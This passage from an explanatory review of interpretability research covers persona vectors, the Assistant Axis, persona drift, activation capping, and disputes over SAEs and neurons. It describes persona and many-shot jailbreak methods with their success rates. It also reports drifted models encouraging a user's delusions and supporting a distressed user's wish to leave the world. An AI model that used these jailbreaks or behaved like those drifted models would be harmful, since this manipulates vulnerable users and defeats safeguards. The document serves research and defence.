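If a weakened Assistant is enough to put a chatbot at risk, how far the model has moved from its default character may matter more than which harmful character it is moving towards. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, have developed this idea in the most detail. In their account, a model learns to play many characters during pretraining, and post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default. But Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes the open models in the study as "only loosely tethered" to the Assistant. An emotional conversation may be enough to pull such a model away from it, even without bad training or a user who wants to cause trouble.

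In this view, harm becomes possible when a model leaves its default character, the Assistant. Developers train the Assistant to refuse dangerous requests and to treat users well, and another character may not share those habits. The new character isn't necessarily harmful, since it may be a poet or a pirate.

### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, which they present as a name for an old idea rather than a new proposal. They distinguish the language model, which is something like an author, from the Assistant, which is a character in the text it writes. They think it is risky to ascribe goals or beliefs to the language model, but reasonable to ascribe them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

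In its formal version, the persona selection model treats training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining leaves the model with a range of possibilities (helpful, rude, manipulative), each with some weight. Every training example then raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. Post-training never reduces the range to a single character, so the conversation itself can go on shifting the weights. In symbols, with ∝ for "is proportional to":

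weight of a character ∝ weight after pretraining × P(training answers | character) × P(conversation so far | character)

The earlier calculation about insecure code used only the pretraining weights and the training answers, but the conversation can matter just as much. Some jailbreaks open with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Suppose that after post-training, a character who complies with everything has a weight of only 0.1%, and that each such exchange is ten times as likely from this character as from the ordinary Assistant. The character's weight would then be 50% after three exchanges and 99% after five. These figures are invented, but they show how a character that post-training has almost eliminated could return within one prompt.

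Some of the evidence for the theory does not involve harm. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claim that the United States has 38 states. The two behaviors are linked only because the same kind of person would say both things. Marks and colleagues also describe a test in which Claude Opus 4's private reasoning began with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

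A sparse autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works on the chat model made from it, which also suggests that post-training reuses most of the existing features. Marks and colleagues warn that this apparent reuse could come from a bias in the tools. Features that post-training creates from scratch may be harder to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones.

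They also leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all the goals belong to the character. At the other, the network is an alien agent, nicknamed the "shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these, post-training might build a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

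One experiment fits poorly with the idea that the model is a strictly neutral simulator. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, in which heads would lead to a harmless probability puzzle and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it gave heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Over many versions of the test, its pretrained counterpart usually assigned the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle whether something other than the Assistant can direct behaviour. If it can, keeping a model in character won't be enough to make it safe.

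### How early the characters form

The theory requires the characters to exist before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by extracting persona vectors from a model at 17 points during its pretraining.

The vectors are the differences of means described earlier, taken from contrasting continuations about Alex. The judge's filter matters most early in pretraining, when much of the output is incoherent and would only add noise. To steer, the researchers add the vector v at a strength that depends on the model:

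h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c is the chosen fraction of it. Because v is divided by its length ‖v‖, the size of the change depends only on c and μ. In the toy example, h = (2, 1, 0) has a length of 2.24. If that is typical, c = 0.5 adds 1.12 along v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gives (2.67, 1.89, 0). The projection onto v rises from 2 to 3.12, close to the average of 3 for answers that show the trait.

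Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors may form even earlier, since the method can't work until the model writes coherent text. The steering effect for evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could already steer the finished chat model.

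The researchers then applied the vectors to the model after each stage of post-training. Instruction fine-tuning weakened only the rudeness vector's effect, probably because the example answers were polite. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect during the next stage, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it only slightly further. None of the stages erased the directions; they only changed how strongly the directions affected the model.

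The findings replicated only partly on a second open model, Apertus-8B. Persona vectors were present at its earliest available snapshot, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and most of them still steered the finished chat model. But the evil vectors from snapshots before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. The persistence of early directions may therefore depend on the model, and it was weakest for the trait of most concern to safety. Both models are also small. The results support the claim that characters form before the Assistant, but they don't show whether a finished chatbot leaves the Assistant persona in ordinary use.

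### A map of 275 roles

To study this, researchers first needed to know where the Assistant stands among the other characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped these characters in three open chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude to list 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each of a role's five prompts gave 1,200 answers per role.

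A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, shown some of it while still identifying as an AI, or ignored it. The researchers averaged the activations over the successful answers for each role, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This left 377 to 463 role vectors for each model.

They then used principal component analysis to find the main differences among these vectors. The method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 such directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other.

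The model's default answers lay near the consultants' end, only 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 covering the whole range of roles. On the next nine components, they were at least 0.27 from either edge. So the largest difference among the characters seems to be how closely they resemble the Assistant. This finding depends partly on the list of roles, since one with fewer fantastical roles and more professional ones might spread out differently. The map's components also explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats, and the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the text.

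For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, which they named the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of default answers) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

Like a persona vector, this direction is a difference of means, but it contrasts one character with the average of all the others. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model. The paper recommends the difference of means to anyone repeating the work, because the first component may not correspond to the Assistant in another model.

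The axis appears to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. The researchers took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the pretrained versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. The Assistant may therefore be based largely on helpful human professionals, with the knowledge that it is an AI added later.

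Steering the chat models showed that the axis affects behaviour. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it said it was a coder called C-17 who prayed to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical when steered furthest. No one had asked for mysticism, so it may be what the average of many dramatic roles looks like.

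Steering the models towards the Assistant made them harder to jailbreak. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone who would answer it. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without the instruction and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with it. Steering lowered the rate significantly, mostly because the models gave safer answers rather than refusing. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and had to suggest ways of disrupting businesses, it proposed vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it.

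### Drift in ordinary conversation

In a jailbreak, the user tries to change the model's character. Lu and colleagues tested whether it also changes when the user isn't trying to change it. They had other language models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations each about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. After every turn, the researchers measured the projection of the model's answer onto the Assistant Axis.

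The models stayed close to their default Assistant character in coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models and with each of the three models that played the user.

A model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, so the data only partly support the gradual slide that the term "persona drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the Assistant. It moved away when users confided something painful, asked for writing in a particular personal voice, or pressed it to say what its existence felt like. The model can still drift over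 a conversation, because each message responds to the one before, but a practical question may bring it back.

In one example of a return to the default character, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and Qwen's projection fell. Several ordinary questions about research and investing raised it again. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

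Coding may keep models in their default character less reliably than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions where the model works on code as an agent, and some drifted substantially. Some began to drift almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary did not reliably restore the original character. The benchmark measures drift through models' self-presentation and tone, so its results aren't directly comparable with projections on the axis. But its sessions are far longer than 15 turns, so they better reflect how programmers now use these models.

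### From drift to harm

Drift matters for safety only if it leads to worse behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this in Qwen with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the default Assistant persona, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation.

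Most of the variation therefore has other causes, most obviously the character itself. Lu and colleagues point out that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. At the Assistant end of the axis, harmful answers were very rare whatever the role. Distance from the Assistant seems to allow harm without determining whether it occurs.

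In one of the simulated conversations, a user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was concerned. Qwen replied cautiously at first but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama gradually became a distressed user's only companion and eventually supported the user's wish to leave the world behind. Neither model was hostile, so a detector tuned to malice, such as the toxic persona latent, might well miss a character that is harmful because it is too devoted to the user.

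### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would alter every answer, including the ones that need no correction, and could make the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a method that acts only when the projection on the Assistant Axis falls too low. They call it activation capping, although in practice it sets a floor:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection h · v is above τ, the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the smaller number is h · v − τ, which is negative, so subtracting that multiple of v raises the projection to exactly τ.

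The toy activation h = (2, 1, 0) shows how this works if v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) now stands for the Assistant. The projection is 2. With a floor of 3, min(2 − 3, 0) = −1, so the new activation is

(2, 1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 0)

and its projection is 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. The activation (3.8, 3.4, 0), with a projection of 5, would stay as it is.

To choose τ, the researchers tested four percentiles of the projections from 912,000 answers, and the 25th worked best. It was also close to the Assistant's average, so some ordinary answers probably fall below τ and are adjusted slightly too. Capping had a useful effect only when it covered several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

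With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). If capping cuts success rates of 65% to 88% by 60%, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreak attempts still succeed. The researchers chose the settings by their scores on these same tests, which probably overstates the result somewhat.

They checked for lost ability with four standard tests:

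| Test | Ability | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Performance stayed about the same overall, and some settings improved it slightly. But none of the four tests measures performance on fiction or sustained role-play, where pulling the model towards the Assistant would be most likely to make its responses worse.

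The researchers also replayed the troubling conversations with capping, using the same user messages. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replay is a limited test because the simulated user's later messages were written in response to the original answers, whereas a real person would have reacted to the new ones.

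Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their users were simulated, and that none of their models was among the most capable at the time or used extended reasoning. They doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the Assistant, some of which may be in the model's weights without showing up in its activations.

A more concrete problem is that the axis differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Two independent English extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Similarity between English and the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise explains only part of the gap, because two independent Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886.

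Yoo and colleagues compared the model's default state in each language with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Only the English default was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's normal answers, especially in the languages with the least text. A developer who used the English floor everywhere would be correcting Swahili speakers' chatbots for drift that hadn't occurred. The study relied on unchecked machine translations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that each language needs its own floor, and probably its own axis.

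### Where the two views agree and where they part

OpenAI's account of harmful features and Anthropic's account of drift both trace harmful characters to pretraining, and both explain emergent misalignment as a shift of weight between characters. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by looking for features that bad training strengthens, and the same team later found helpful-assistant latents that the same training weakens.

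Vetter and colleagues found two changes in each of their four open models after training on subtly harmful advice. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features related to refusals, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Reversing either change by steering could substantially reduce misalignment. Because the two changes occur together, these results can't show which one causes the harm.

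*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of a smaller model, suggests that drift may itself consist of specific features. The study compared Gemma-3-4B's features when it answered as the Assistant, played a role (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and wrote stories. Of the features that passed the study's filters at a middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 with the roles but only 7 with the stories. A chatbot in a role is apparently still partly the Assistant, with other features added.

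Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached Assistant from a model absorbed in a role or story, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. Models sometimes entered this state when a user expressed strong emotion, even without a request for role-play, and their replies became theatrical. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. The researchers regard it as the feature-level counterpart of movement along the Assistant Axis.

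The views differ over what makes a model harmful. If leaving the default Assistant character is enough, blocking a harmful character's features would do little to prevent harm as long as the model could still leave its default. If specific features are responsible, blocking them should prevent the harm even when the model can still leave its default.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions for the reckless character. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, removing these directions from its activations throughout. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

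The reckless directions overlapped with the Assistant direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565, so the treatment might have worked by preventing drift. Nadaf therefore repeated the treatment but removed only the part of the reckless directions that lay outside the Assistant direction. The misalignment rate was again 0.0%, even though the model could still move along the Assistant direction, which favours the specific-feature view. However, the treated model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the procedure may have blocked that learning altogether rather than just its spread to other subjects. The result also comes from only one model so far.

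*Social Priors* (2026) provides a second case in which drift seems to be a side effect. The researchers fine-tuned models on different descriptions of AI users, which changed how the models trusted and cooperated. All the fine-tuned models moved away from the Assistant along the axis, but when the researchers capped that movement, the models endorsed what they had learned about AI users as strongly as before.

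These two experiments concern changes made by training, but the best evidence for the drift view comes from changes within a conversation, where the weights stay fixed and capping did alter the outcome. Each view may be right about a different route to harm.

Both also assume that the model's set of characters survives bad training and that only the weight on each character changes. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, question this. They had four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale 73% of the time, up from 19%, and all four models were less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same person. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different people also varied along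 fewer directions.

Costa and Vicente conclude that training on harmful data damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as changing which one it favours. Training on secure code caused much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48% and accounted for most of the lost consistency, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. If the rest is specific to harmful data, some misaligned answers may come from a model that no longer plays any character well. Neither a toxic persona nor distance from the Assistant would fully describe those answers.

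## The view that features are poor guides to how models work

The toxic persona latent and the Assistant Axis are both directions, and research on them leans on an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a well-trained language model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, takes two more precise claims from a 2024 research update by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that when several features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger feature, or one the model is surer of, has a longer vector. In symbols:

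activation = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of a concept and each s is its strength. If this description is right, a developer can measure malice by projection, add or subtract it in any amount, and suppress a harmful feature while restoring a helpful one without the two changes interfering. Otherwise, a direction that works in one experiment may have a different effect at another strength or alongside another vector.

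### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt, of Columbia University, published two counterexamples in November 2026. He found his vectors by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, rather than by subtracting averages. He searched for a vector that made the desired answers more likely when added to the model's activations, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions more than necessary.

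In the first experiment, he looked for one vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model towards one task, such as writing with a negative tone about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and each of the other strengths steered it towards a different task and none of the others. If scaling a vector scaled the intensity of a behaviour, the four strengths would produce four degrees of the same behaviour.

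The second experiment added together two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. The sum should have produced some mixture of the two tasks, but it steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

A toy calculation makes this less mysterious. The layers after the steered one contain units whose output isn't proportional to their input. A simple unit of this kind computes r(x) = max(x, 0), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let p be the projection of the steered activation on v, and combine three such units:

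r(p − 2) − 2 × r(p − 3) + r(p − 4)

The result is 0 when p is 2, rises to 1 when p is 3, and is 0 again from 4 upwards. Together, these units therefore respond to a medium push but not to a large one. Another three could respond only around p = 6 and set off a different behaviour. Adding two vectors can likewise have an effect that neither has alone. If x and y are the amounts of two vectors, r(x + y − 1) is 0 when either is present alone at strength 1, and 1 when both are. Real models have smoother units and far more of them, and nobody knows whether Hewitt's vectors rely on anything this simple, but in a network built from such parts, a longer vector need not produce more of the same effect.

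The experiments refute the claim that scaling and addition hold for every direction that steers a model. Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may still be linear. He also accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that better networks tend to form simple representations of complex concepts. But he objects to treating linearity as reliable enough to build safety methods on.

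Earlier counterexamples were less serious. Some models arrange the days of the week in a ring, but a linear probe can still read the day from it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* argues that a single SAE direction gives only a partial view of a curved structure. In another study, small recurrent networks stored positions in onion-like layers, but those networks had little in common with a chatbot.

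An obvious objection is that Hewitt deliberately searched for strange vectors. The model may never produce a vector optimised to do four things by itself, whereas a persona vector comes from the model's own activations on real text. Hewitt rejects this distinction. He argues that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that this may be possible.

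The objection has some force as a point about how a model normally represents malice, but much less as a point about what will happen when a developer adds a vector, because steering often pushes activations outside their normal range anyway. In a mild case from the work on the Assistant Axis, stronger steering changed Qwen's persona from an ordinary software developer to a mystic. Hewitt advises expecting complicated reactions to any intervention and relying on strong evaluations. For persona vectors, that would mean testing the exact strength and combination that a developer plans to use.

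### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

One can accept that models represent concepts as directions and still think that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the wrong directions. The best-known evidence that they do came in 2025 from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had invested heavily in SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious safety problems, SAEs should already be competitive on some ordinary task.

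The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and chose the task of recognising when a user means harm. Their training data combined harmful requests with everyday instructions. To make the task harder, they attached jailbreaks to some harmful requests and wrapped some alarming text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that did not appear in the 4,046 training examples. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on this test because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn incidental patterns in the training data.

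An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

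Part of the problem was that the SAE apparently lost information that helps to recognise harm in a new setting. Smith and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.0024 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chats. The researchers also considered that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it.

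SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such flaws too, and that SAE probes seldom beat ordinary ones in their wider comparison. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority.

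These results are evidence against SAEs and, if anything, in favour of directions. A linear probe is a direction, and this one generalised to jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, compared methods of steering. It took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE latents for Gemma 2 models and asked each method to work a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave every answer three marks from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and AxBench combined them as a harmonic mean:

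score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A method that forces the concept in but ruins the answer therefore scores close to zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt did best, averaging about 0.9. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, scored about 0.6. Difference of means scored about 0.24 and SAE latents less than 0.2. Difference of means was also better than SAE latents at detecting concepts in text.

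The labels now seem responsible for much of the SAEs' poor performance. A label usually describes the text that activates a latent, which may differ from what the model writes when steered with it. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* chose labels by a different method and brought SAEs level with AxBench's LoRA baseline, though that baseline was well below prompting. AxBench's poor result for labelled latents did not directly test the method used in the work on harmful personas, because Wang and colleagues picked their ten latents by steering with them and looked at the labels afterwards.

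Some later findings are harder to explain by labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, but there is no list of a real model's true features to check against.

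Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors with SAE latents for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. If both capture the same concept, an SAE should decompose the steering vector into latents that include the matching one. Across four ways of making the vectors and five layers, the matching latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. Either the vectors steer the model without encoding the concept, or the latents don't represent the concepts they are labeled with. *Steering LLMs?* makes the second explanation at least plausible.

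### Back to the neurons

Researchers built SAEs because they had concluded that they couldn't interpret individual neurons. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it seems to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share. On this account, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them, as SAEs were designed to do, before studying anything else.

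Nick Cammarata helped to establish this picture, but in October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in an essay that he and others had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also revisits a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons for later layers to recover. He found that nothing in the network uses that combination.

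His new evidence from image models is an experiment with InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and by his count 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things together. The neurons in his smaller networks instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

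He thinks most of the remaining apparent muddle comes from neurons that take on new, related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had two unrelated functions, although each step was a reasonable extension of the one before.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as a single thing.

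In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This was a lenient test, however, because the comparison was with random text. The researchers concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

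The theoretical case comes from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

feed-forward output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, which changes from token to token, and *w* is a vector that stays the same. Earlier research was mostly about what makes *a* large. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what *w* contributes to the model's answer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

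They use this approach to answer three old objections to neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

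These doubts are no reason to despair of interpretability, and Cammarata says he is far more hopeful about it than he was. The doubts are about the second network, which approximates the first and adds its own errors. If the model's own parts are readable, researchers can study those instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do.

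The implications for personas are less clear. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to be packed together in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and packing everywhere would create too much noise. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are directions in the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many neurons from many layers. A trait such as malice might come from hundreds of readable neurons acting together, and a direction could still be the more convenient summary of them.

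### How well the doubts hold up

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote AxBench, called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a more specific reply published at the end of November, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The share falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, an explanation with 286,000 parts would be too long for anyone to read. However,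 the count includes neurons that do routine work such as grammar, so far fewer may matter for a particular trait.

SAEs have a better record at discovery than at detection or steering. In DeepMind's test and AxBench, the target was known in advance, and a trained probe is hard to beat when there is a known target and labelled examples. Wang and colleagues used an SAE to find the toxic persona latent without looking for a particular feature. Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to remain useful for this kind of exploration, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes work on a new type of SAE. Still, Wang and colleagues had a test for misalignment to guide them. Nadaf later found directions for a reckless character without an SAE, although by then others had shown that such a character was worth looking for.

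The best reply to Hewitt is that additive steering often does what researchers expect. For example, the persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the intended traits far more than control vectors did. Hewitt accepts that steering often works, but his examples show that a vector's success at the strengths tested is weak evidence about other strengths and combinations.

### Disputes that evidence can decide

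Researchers could test Hewitt's worry on persona vectors without agreeing on what makes a vector natural. They could steer with the existing vectors at many strengths and in pairs, and score every answer for a wide range of traits as well as the intended one. If malice rises steadily with steering strength until the text breaks down, and combining the malice and sycophancy vectors produces answers that are both malicious and sycophantic, then scaling and adding vectors are good enough approximations for steering. If an unrelated trait appears at some middle strength, that would be a serious problem for controlling chatbots this way.

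Latents and neurons should be compared in a blind contest. Several teams would each use a different tool to find out what was wrong with the same altered model, without knowing the answer beforehand. There are early results for neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

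Cammarata's figure of 90% can also be checked, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to do so. The choice of text could matter as much as the labels. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, and on system prompts and jailbreaks, where harmful characters tend to appear. testingthewaters also proposes that any explanation of a model's behaviour, whether it uses directions, latents or neurons, should predict that behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

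## How language models work out what someone believes

Research on how models track beliefs comes fairly close to the standard that testingthewaters proposes, because it has produced step-by-step accounts that predict which wrong answer a model will give after someone alters its activations. It also matters for harmful personas, because a flatterer tells people what they already believe, and a deceiver must track both the truth and what the victim thinks is true. If a model had separate machinery for representing other people's minds, a developer could monitor it for signs of manipulation, but monitoring would reveal much less if the model uses the same parts for many other things.

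Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Most experiments on how language models do this internally deal only with belief, and most use some version of a single test.

### The Sally-Anne test

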